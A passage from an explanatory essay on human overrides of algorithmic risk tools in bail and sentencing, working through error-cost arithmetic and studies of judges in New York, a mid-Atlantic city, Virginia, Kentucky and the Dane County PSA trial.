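Whether a judge's final say leaves defendants and the public better off depends partly on how many errors it prevents or causes. Suppose a judge and a risk-scoring system each give a yes-or-no answer in the same 1,000 cases, and they agree in 700. Some of those shared answers are wrong, but the decision is the same whoever has the final say, so those 700 cases don't affect the comparison.

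In the other 300 cases, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the judge is right in 120 and the system in 180. Giving the judge the final say then produces 180 errors in these cases, compared with 120 if the court always follows the system. The judge's final say therefore adds 60 errors per 1,000 cases. In general, if the two disagree in *N* cases and the judge is right in a share *q* of them, the final say adds *N*(1 − 2*q*) errors, so it does harm whenever *q* is below one half.

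A judge need not override every time she disagrees, though. Suppose she has private information in 50 of the 300 cases and is right in 40 of them. In the other 250, she has only a general impression and is right in 80. If she overrides only in the 50, she makes 10 errors there, and following the system in the rest produces 80 more. That makes 90 errors, compared with 120 if she never overrides and 180 if she always does.

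People find it hard to be this selective. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) analyzes data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted how defendants would behave on release. The participants' first guess was closer to the truth than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's answer made the final prediction worse.

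Data from real courts also lack some of the outcomes this calculation needs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations of the PSA pretrial tool. In 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the two disagreed in 284, or 30%. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without requiring a deposit. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation.

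Researchers can check how the 195 releases turned out, but not how the 89 cash bail cases would have turned out without the deposit. Statisticians call this gap the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results for the PSA that fit the data, instead of guessing the missing outcomes.

### When one error is worse than the other

Counting errors treats a needless week in jail and an assault as equally bad. To weigh them separately, let *p* be the chance that a defendant offends if released, *D* the cost of a needless detention and *V* the cost of an offence. Releasing the defendant costs *pV* on average, and detaining them costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is better when *pV* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to

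*p* < *D* / (*D* + *V*).

Suppose *p* is 0.3. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the judge should release the defendant. If an offence is four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the judge should detain the defendant. Out of 100 such defendants, detaining everyone would cause 70 needless detentions, and releasing everyone would lead to 30 offences. If each offence is four times as bad, those 30 offences are as bad as 120 needless detentions.

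A judge and a system's designers can therefore agree that the risk is 30% and still disagree about what to do. A judge who detains all 100 would be counted as wrong 70 times in a plain error count, even if the law endorsed the four-to-one ratio. The formula can also be used to calculate the values behind a threshold. For example, a policy of detaining anyone with a risk above 5% implies that an offence is 19 times as bad as a needless detention.

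The judge in the first example can do less harm than the system, even though she is wrong more often, if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose she is usually the harsher of the two. In 250 of the 300 disagreements, she detains someone the system would release, rightly in 100 cases and needlessly in 150. In the other 50, she releases someone the system would detain, rightly in 20 cases and with an offence in 30. She is still right in only 120 of the 300 disagreements. Her decisions lead to 150 needless detentions and 30 offences, while following the system would lead to 20 needless detentions and 100 offences. She therefore does less harm than the system if an offence is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless detention.

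People may never agree on the right ratio. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest finding out which ratios would favour the human, which would favour the alternative, and for which the data are inconclusive. If one arrangement is better at every ratio that anyone would defend, people can choose it without resolving their disagreement over values.

The formula rests on the questionable assumption that detention does no harm to someone who would have offended. That person also loses a job or time with their children. If detention does harm *D* to whoever is detained, release is better when *p* < *D*/*V*. For example, if an offence is twice as bad as a detention and the risk is 40%, detention is better under the first formula and release is better under the second. Both formulas add together harms to different people, so they cannot be used to judge whether it is fair to harm one person for another's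 safety.

### Insurance against a broken system

A judge who makes things slightly worse on ordinary days might still be worth having if the system sometimes fails badly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that her final say normally costs 60 extra errors per 1,000 cases. But when a software fault scrambles the criminal records that the system reads, her final say prevents 400. If a share *b* of batches of 1,000 cases is affected, the final say pays for itself when

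400*b* > 60(1 − *b*), or *b* > 60/460, which is about 13%.

This holds only if she notices the fault. If she notices half the time and otherwise follows the bad advice, the saving averages 200, and breakdowns must affect about 23% of batches for overriding to help those affected. If she never notices, no breakdown rate is high enough. Experiments with clinicians have tested whether professionals notice. Noti and Chen cite many studies in which people were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong.

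Few courts would keep a tool that failed in one batch out of eight, so protection against breakdowns is a weak argument for giving the final say to a judge who overrides freely, but a much better one if she overrides rarely. If she overrode only for a specific reason, and so cut the errors her overrides cause when the system is working normally from 60 to 20, her final say would prevent more errors than it caused once breakdowns affected about 5% of batches. Automatic checks that alert her to a fault would also help, since she could follow the system until one went off.

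### Effort and delegation

These calculations treat the judge's accuracy as fixed, but people may take less care when they know that a machine will decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. An organisation gives the final say to either a human or an AI, and each may discover how good the available options are. The AI succeeds with a fixed probability. The human's chance of success rises with effort, which the human would rather avoid.

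The two also choose differently, with the AI picking the option that is best for the organisation and the human picking a personal favourite that is worse for it. If the one with authority discovers nothing, they accept the other's suggestion.

The human works harder when holding the final say, because the effort is more likely to change what happens. Without the final say, the human may stop paying attention. The following example uses invented figures and the formulas of Athey and colleagues to show how large the effect can be. The human's favourite option is worth 90 to the organisation, and the best option is worth 100. The best option gives the human half as much satisfaction as the favourite, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

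With no AI, the human always finds the favourite and the organisation gets 90. Suppose the organisation adds an AI that succeeds 40% of the time. If the human has the final say, the human's success rate falls to 80% and the organisation gets 80. If the AI has the final say, the human's success rate falls to 60% and the organisation gets about 72. So the organisation is worse off with this AI, and worst off with the AI in charge. Giving the AI authority is the better choice only when it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. If it never fails, the organisation gets 100 with the AI in charge and 95 with the human in charge.

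Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, because people then stay alert. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", which makes biased choices that the human dislikes and so works harder to avoid. In a court, that would mean giving judges scores known to be bad, and defendants would suffer whenever a tired judge accepted one.

In the model's basic version, the AI either identifies the best option or detects that it hasn't, so it is never confidently wrong. The judge and the AI therefore disagree about goals, not facts, which leaves out disagreements where an override could correct a mistake. An extension lets the AI sometimes recommend a worse option. The model also measures success by the organisation's gains. That suits a trucking company deciding how much to trust its drivers, but a better result for a hospital may not be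 better for its patients.

### Automating some cases and leaving others to people

Authority can also vary from case to case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) consider an AI that gives the probability *x* that a statement is true. They assume the AI is *calibrated*, so about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. They then measure how often people are right after seeing the same *x*. The AI should decide the cases where it would be right more often than people, and people should decide the rest.

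An experiment in July 2024 tested this on fact-checking. Each of 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate, made without internet access, of the chance that the statement was true. When the AI put that chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than if they had followed it. A second experiment, in September 2024, tested several arrangements on new participants.

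| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting people make the final decision on every statement led to about 10 more errors per 1,000 than leaving them out. Letting them decide only the uncertain statements led to about 16 fewer. Showing them the AI's estimate on those statements made almost no difference, because an uncertain estimate contains little information.

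Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made poor use of the AI mainly because they were too confident in what they had found out for themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. As Athey and colleagues predicted, people put in less effort when they saw the AI's estimates, but the drop was only about 10% and barely affected how much they learned.

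An August 2026 revision estimates results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access. The model alone is right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour would reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points more than the model alone, and would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o.

The method depends on assumptions that would often fail in a court or hospital. People's accuracy must depend only on the probability they see, which is most plausible when the human and the AI have separate evidence. The fact-checkers' judgments overlapped only slightly with GPT-4o's, but a bail judge's decision and a risk score may both be based on the same missed court dates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *correlation neglect*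 for treating AI advice as independent of what one already knows despite such shared evidence. A judge who does this counts the missed dates twice and becomes too sure of the result.

The fact-checking experiment also weighted every error equally. If an offence is four times as bad as a needless detention, the closest decisions involve defendants with a risk near 20% rather than 50%, so a court would have to send different cases to the judge. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other goals as long as researchers can measure the results, but for bail many results are missing.

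Calibration is the assumption that matters most for safety. Designers can correct an AI whose estimates slowly drift from the truth, but a sudden fault may leave it both wrong and confident. Selective automation would then bypass the judge in the worst cases. A court that automates cases where the AI is confident therefore needs another way to detect failures, such as having people decide a random sample of those cases.

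### Advice that changes the cost of a mistake

Even when a judge decides every case, advice can change what a mistake costs her personally. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from the same *D*/(*D* + *V*) threshold and add a penalty, Δ, that the judge expects if she releases someone against advice and the person offends. It might be an audit, bad publicity or her own regret. Her threshold for release after advice to detain becomes

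*D* / (*D* + *V* + Δ).

A judge who thinks the two errors equally bad has a threshold of 0.5, so she would normally release the defendant with a 30% risk. If the system advises detention and she expects a penalty twice as large as *D*, her threshold drops to 0.25 and she detains. Her 30% estimate may already account for the advice, so she is detaining the defendant to protect herself, not because she has changed her mind about the risk.

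McLaughlin and Spiess use a stylised example to show how this wastes information. The judge and the system each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. With equal error costs, a judge working alone is wrong in 25% of cases. A simple recommendation to release or detain cuts that to 12.5%. If she also fears a penalty for releasing against advice, her error rate is about 14% when the penalty is as large as *D* and *V* combined, and almost 19% when it is so large that she never releases against advice.

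The advice still helps in this example, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that it can also be worse than no advice. This happens when penalties are heavy and the system has much less information than the judge, because she then follows poor advice and ignores what she knows.

Advice can also make a mistake seem less bad to the person deciding. A judge who thinks an offence is four times as bad as a needless detention will detain a defendant with a 30% risk of offending, because her threshold is a fifth. If the legislature recommends release and will share the blame, an offence may seem only twice as bad to her. Her threshold then rises to a third, and she releases the defendant. Albright proposes this mechanism for Kentucky.

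A rival explanation is that some Kentucky judges had ignored the risk levels until the new law made them consider them. To test this, Albright looked at people with no risk factors who faced minor charges. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low-risk, but decisions to release them without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Whether that kind of influence is good depends on whether the judge and the system's designer agree about *D* and *V* to begin with, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes. If they do, any extra pressure to comply makes decisions worse. But if the judge has been jailing people more readily than the law intends, the same pressure may correct her. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that she understands what the advice implies about risk, which is hard if she sees only the word "detain".

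Their main remedy is to let the system withhold a recommendation when it is unsure. They prove that if withholding carries no penalty, a designer who knows enough about the judge and the system can always choose when the system gives a recommendation so that the judge does at least as well as she or the system would alone. Noti and Chen tested a related idea with 1,096 online participants, who each estimated the risk that 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants answered first, and software showed them the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that seeing the estimate would help, which was 37% of the time. Their average error was 38 percentage points, compared with 42 for people who always saw the estimate.

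The selective advice also changed the mix of errors, cutting the false-positive rate from 38% to 23% but raising the false-negative rate from 42% to 51%. If 30% of defendants would break their terms, which is about the share in the data behind the experiment, that means roughly 106 fewer false positives and 29 more false negatives per 1,000 defendants. This is a clear improvement if the two errors are equally bad, but a slight loss if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive.

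## What court records show about judges who overrode risk scores

Court records are limited evidence for assessing overrides because they do not show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the problem is inherent, because the data for testing a new way of making decisions come from the old way.

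### Missing outcomes and other aims

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. One such assumption is that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. This can make a judge seem needlessly harsh, because the judge may have jailed someone over a threat to a witness that the data do not mention, which makes that defendant more dangerous than the record suggests.

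The result can depend on how researchers assume jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm, assuming at one extreme that every jailed defendant would have behaved well and at the other that every one would have misbehaved. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

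The second obstacle is that a judge may care about something the tool does not predict, which researchers call the *omitted payoffs* problem. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend, but think him too young to deserve a long sentence. If he does reoffend, that does not mean she misjudged the risk. The problem is smaller for bail than for sentencing, because the law often limits bail judges to the risks of flight and new crime, while sentencing judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

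Court schedules help researchers estimate the missing outcomes. In many cities, whichever judge is on duty hears the bail case, so defendants arrested at about the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Over thousands of cases, lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. If one judge released everyone, her defendants' outcomes would show how her colleagues' defendants would behave if they were all released too. No judge releases everyone, but some come close, and researchers can extend the trend across judges to estimate what would happen at 100% release. Random assignment doesn't help with omitted payoffs, so researchers have to make assumptions about what judges may legitimately care about and check whether the results hold when those assumptions change.

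### Judges and a model they never saw

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known early comparison of judges' decisions with a model's predictions. It used New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The researchers trained the model on the records after the fact, so the judges had no advice from it to override. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from every level of risk, not just the highest.

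Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could also have narrowed racial gaps. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The simulation replaces judges entirely, so a court that lets judges ignore the model's advice should expect smaller gains.

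The simulation assumed that all the judges had the same values and private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) reanalyzed the New York records with weaker assumptions. It tested, for each judge separately, whether any consistent set of values, together with any private information, could explain the decisions.

Suppose 40% of the defendants a judge releases from the riskiest tenth miss court, while at most 20% of those she jails from the safest tenth would have missed it. She may have had private reasons for each choice, but no single limit on acceptable risk could justify both groups of decisions. Because cases are randomly assigned to judges, the records of more lenient judges can be used to set an upper limit on how often the jailed defendants would have missed court.

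*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between them. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. The true share could be higher, because a judge can pass the paper's test and still predict badly. When the outcome also included rearrest, the minimum rose to 64%. The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the safest fifth or the riskiest fifth, and every judge passed in the middle of the range.

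The test still needs some limit on what judges may value, because if they could value anything, no decision would count as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig allow a judge to apply different standards by race and age, for instance, or by race and seriousness of charge, but not by every fact in the file. The test can therefore err when one fact affects both a defendant's risk and the harm of jailing them. A single parent may find it harder to get to court and may also lose more by going to jail, so a judge who releases such parents to spare them that loss could be misclassified as a poor predictor.

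Who should have the final say depends partly on which cases judges get wrong. In a 2022 version of the study, Rambachan estimated that letting an algorithm decide only the safest and riskiest cases would do at least as well as the judges who made mistakes, and up to 20% better, on a combined measure of missed court dates and detention. Letting it decide every case could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the measure gave to needless detention. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the estimates may not describe its judges today.

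### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues studied real overrides in a court where judges saw a tool's advice and often rejected it. The court is in a large mid-Atlantic city, which they do not name. Their data cover 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Their 2023 working paper gives the details, and the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 reports the same main result.

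The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear and one for the risk of new criminal activity. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new criminal activity, about 16% of the total. Judges released 54% of them. Of the defendants the tool recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail. In every 1,000 cases, there were roughly 85 lenient overrides and 100 harsh ones. Defendants who could not pay their bail count as detained, so in some of the harsh overrides the judge may have expected the defendant to go home.

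Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 90% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 90% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Because the release rates are the same, any difference in misconduct has to come from her choice of whom to release.

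Measured by misconduct among released defendants, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%. The 69% estimate is even less precise, with a standard error of 14 points, while the estimated average loss of 2.4 points has a standard error of only half a point.

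Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these numbers imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. It is hard to believe that judges jailed people who were so much safer than those they released. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain enough that the rate among jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, and a rate near the top of that range would be more plausible.

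Angelova and colleagues also tested the main finding without extending the trend beyond the most lenient judge. They instead used best- and worst-case outcomes for the defendants whom even that judge jailed, and at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The city's law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a comparison with the algorithm is less likely than in most courts to miss other goals the judges had. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, or have favoured some defendants. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education level and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who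 posed the same risk. The more accurate judges tended to be fairer, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

The result applies to one tool, and another might deserve less trust. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that when the PSA and the judge disagreed, the PSA's advice tended to be harsher than the judge's decision. But the mid-Atlantic tool only added up points from a short list of facts, and when Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

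### What the better judges did differently

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and the second lowered it by 1.5. The second group also includes judges whose records were too uncertain to put them in the first.

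The better judges did not override risk scores less often than the others, and they did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear difference among several characteristics, and with 62 judges it could be due to chance.

Both groups also weighed the facts behind the risk score in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues showed this by training a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they used was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by weighing those facts in their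 usual way and ignoring everything else.

These judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, using a report that listed the scores and the advice along with things the tool ignored, such as the person's address, the details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Most of the judges' extra information therefore came from the report rather than from meeting the defendant, so a tool could in principle use it too.

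The less accurate judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which were weak predictors of risk. They were easier on people accused of violence against an adult and people with a warning from the pretrial officer, even though both factors predicted misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same scores, although the report had no information about what a defendant could afford. The more accurate judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

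The clearest evidence of harm comes from judges' decisions after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the judge's next four shifts, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, returning to normal by the fourth. The extra detentions were mainly of people the tool recommended releasing. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges in the better group did not react this way.

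The later defendants were no different from earlier ones, so some of them were jailed because of what someone else had done. If the judges had become better at spotting danger, misconduct should have fallen among the people they still released, but it barely changed. That estimate is imprecise, so a small improvement is possible. Even so, these overrides would be hard to defend to the people who were jailed.

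A court would find it hard to leave discretion only with the better judges. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half, but most judges' individual results are too uncertain to rank them reliably, and their CVs are little help. It would be easier to limit the reasons for an override, for instance by allowing one for a documented threat to a witness but not for an out-of-state address. Angelova and colleagues also suggest adding the useful facts to the algorithm, which would reduce the better judges' advantage over it.

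### Virginia judges and young defendants

In Virginia, judges' departures from a risk tool seem to reflect a disagreement about values. In the early 2000s, the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

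Judges paid attention to the scores. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation against prison or jail. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who qualified. Across all nonviolent offenders, longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. If the tool had helped judges lock up the right people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a drop.

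Young defendants gained most when judges overrode the tool. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Even with these overrides, the tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the tool, it would have raised that chance by 15 points and made young defendants' sentences 53% longer, also relative to older defendants.

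A defendant's job and marital status also predicted more lenient departures, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Black defendants got longer sentences than white defendants with the same score, and in the courts that responded most to the tool, the racial gap grew after it was introduced. Judges' freedom to depart from the score allowed both this disparity and leniency toward the young. Leniency toward the young can be defended on principle, since many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, but there is no comparable defence for treating white defendants more leniently.

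Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges strictly following the risk tool and found that fewer people would have been imprisoned overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have been slightly higher, which the legislature might have accepted, since it had introduced the tool to reduce imprisonment. The simulation is less reliable than the mid-Atlantic estimates because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

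The tool's influence also faded over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find it useful. The decline is some evidence against the fear that judges will gradually come to accept any score they are given, though it comes from one state and a simple points system. It also suggests that a trial lasting a few months could overstate a tool's long-term effect.

### Recommendations, blame and elections

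Some decisions depend on how exposed the judge is to criticism. Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. But sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because a low score gave judges a "political shield" if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Judges told them in interviews that releasing the wrong person has far worse consequences for a judge than jailing the wrong person.

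Albright offers a similar explanation for Kentucky, and had better data for separating the effect of the advice from the effect of the score. From June 2011, defendants in the low and moderate risk bands got a new lenient recommendation, while those in the high band did not. Albright compared how bail decisions changed for the two groups. Lenient bail rose by about 50% for defendants with the recommendation.

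Some judges had ignored the risk bands until the new law, so Albright adjusted for this using the line between low and moderate risk, where the band changed but the recommendation did not. The jump in judges' decisions at that line, before and after the law, suggested that they had already been using the bands in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases gives the estimated effect of 30–40% for the recommendation itself, near the line between moderate and high risk.

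Albright also cites Hausman (2024) on Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that detains immigrants. The agency's release rate fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time.

In Kentucky, judges leaned toward release when they were protected from blame, whereas an approaching election seems to make judges more willing to follow advice to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that misconduct rates hardly changed when judges in competitive partisan races followed that advice more often. A defendant with a hearing in October could therefore stay in jail even though the same judge would have released them in December, after the election, with little sign that this made anyone safer. These judges were overriding the tool less, so a low override rate doesn't prove that a court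 is using its advice well.

### Harm to defendants and to the public

Angelova and colleagues estimated what the overrides cost in the mid-Atlantic city. If the judges had kept their release rates but chosen whom to release by risk score, there would have been about 300 fewer offences a year, saving society at least $2.8 million. This estimate is conservative because it uses the least costly crime in each category, such as assault instead of murder. They also considered releasing everyone, which would have freed about 1,950 more people a year and produced roughly $58 million in earnings and benefits for them and the state.

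The second option would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but increase the total amount of misconduct. If about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, freeing 1,950 of them would add roughly 170 cases a year. Many people would accept that to keep the rest of the 1,950 out of jail, but the victims in those cases would bear the harm.

Misconduct is only a rough measure of harm to the public. Many crimes never reach the police, and rearrest depends partly on where the police patrol, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. A tool trained on arrests could therefore seem to outperform a judge because it predicts police activity better than it predicts crime. Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, but missing one may hurt nobody. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests taken separately. This lessens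 the concern about policing, which would not distort all three in the same way.

Comparisons of misconduct rates leave out harm to defendants, which is harder to see in court records. The records show who was jailed but not who lost a job or home as a result. Detention before trial also makes a conviction more likely, as Albright notes, so a harsh override can affect a defendant long after the bail case ends.

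These methods also cannot identify which of the jailed defendants should have gone free, because they estimate rates for groups. Even if a court knew that one in eleven of the people it jailed would have offended, it would not know which one, and the other ten could not prove they were not that person. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that many arguments over cash bail, such as whether it "punishes the poor", are about what would have happened to a particular person under a different decision. Whether it was just to jail any of these defendants also depends on how much risk a person must pose before the state may jail them without a conviction, which court records cannot settle.

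## Trials of algorithmic advice with judges and caseworkers

Court records give only indirect evidence of what judges would have done with different advice. In a randomised trial, which is a more direct test, researchers show the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. The people in the two groups are alike on average, so if one group fares better, the advice is the likely reason.

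Most earlier experiments took place outside court. In two 2019 studies, one by Green and Chen and the other by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted how defendants would behave from short case descriptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such experiments give people and algorithms comparable tasks but simplify the information a real judge has.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of a risk score with a real judge took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff gave the judge a printout only if the last digit was even. The printout showed the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history on which they were based.

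The judge also had information that the PSA does not use. In every case, this included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes also told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether the defendant had a job or family there.

The trial assigned cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses cover the first year of cases, or 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. The judge chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant promise to return to court without paying anything, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free.

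The printout did not make the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 defendants when given the printout and 705 of 943 when not. The printout reduced disagreement with the PSA's advice from 30% of cases to 24.5%. In most of the remaining disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the PSA advised. The judge rejected 48% of the printed recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

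To find out whether the decisions got better, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to account for not knowing how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. They could do this because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 520 of these people without the printout and 510 with it, needless cash bail rises from 180 to 190. The researchers don't need to know the true number, because the rise is 10 as long as that number is the same in both groups.

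They found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, whether they counted needless cash bail, signature bonds that ended in misconduct, or both together. The judge also didn't clearly get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Imai and colleagues saw hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores, but these came from preliminary data and small groups.

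### What would have happened if the PSA had decided

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how the PSA alone would have compared with the judge. The clearest finding concerns violent crime, and counts from Imai and colleagues help explain it.

In the group without printouts, the judge was more lenient than the PSA in 195 cases and harsher in 89. Only 36 of all the people with signature bonds in that group committed a new violent offence. The assumptions most favourable to the PSA are that all 36 were among the 195 and that none of the 89 would have been violent. Under those assumptions, the judge was wrong 125 times (36 plus 89) and the PSA 159 times (195 minus 36), so the PSA made at least 34 more errors than the judge.

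The reason is that the PSA's advice was harsh. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent offence. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the PSA may have recommended cash bail because a defendant was likely to miss court.

For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the PSA alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, they favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Below these thresholds, the data are inconclusive. Many people would say that a violent offence is more than three times as bad as needless cash bail, which falls below the second threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no ratio from 1:100 to 100:1 at which the data favoured the PSA alone.

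They also looked for cases in which the advice was worth showing. The best rule they found was to show it only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. This rule would have prevented about one error per 100 cases.

The trial tested only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, and that judge decided cases both with and without the printouts. If the judge learned something from the printouts and applied it to cases without them, the trial would understate the effect of the advice. The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. Cash bail also did not always lead to jail, because some defendants paid it. Some people with signature bonds, meanwhile, stayed in jail for other reasons, such as a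 request from immigration authorities.

The PSA was also a simple tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers seem to have estimated each factor's weight with a standard statistical model and then rounded it to a whole number. A better system might have changed the judge's decisions more, or improved them. But the small effect fits their wider review, which concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

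### Why the bail records point the other way

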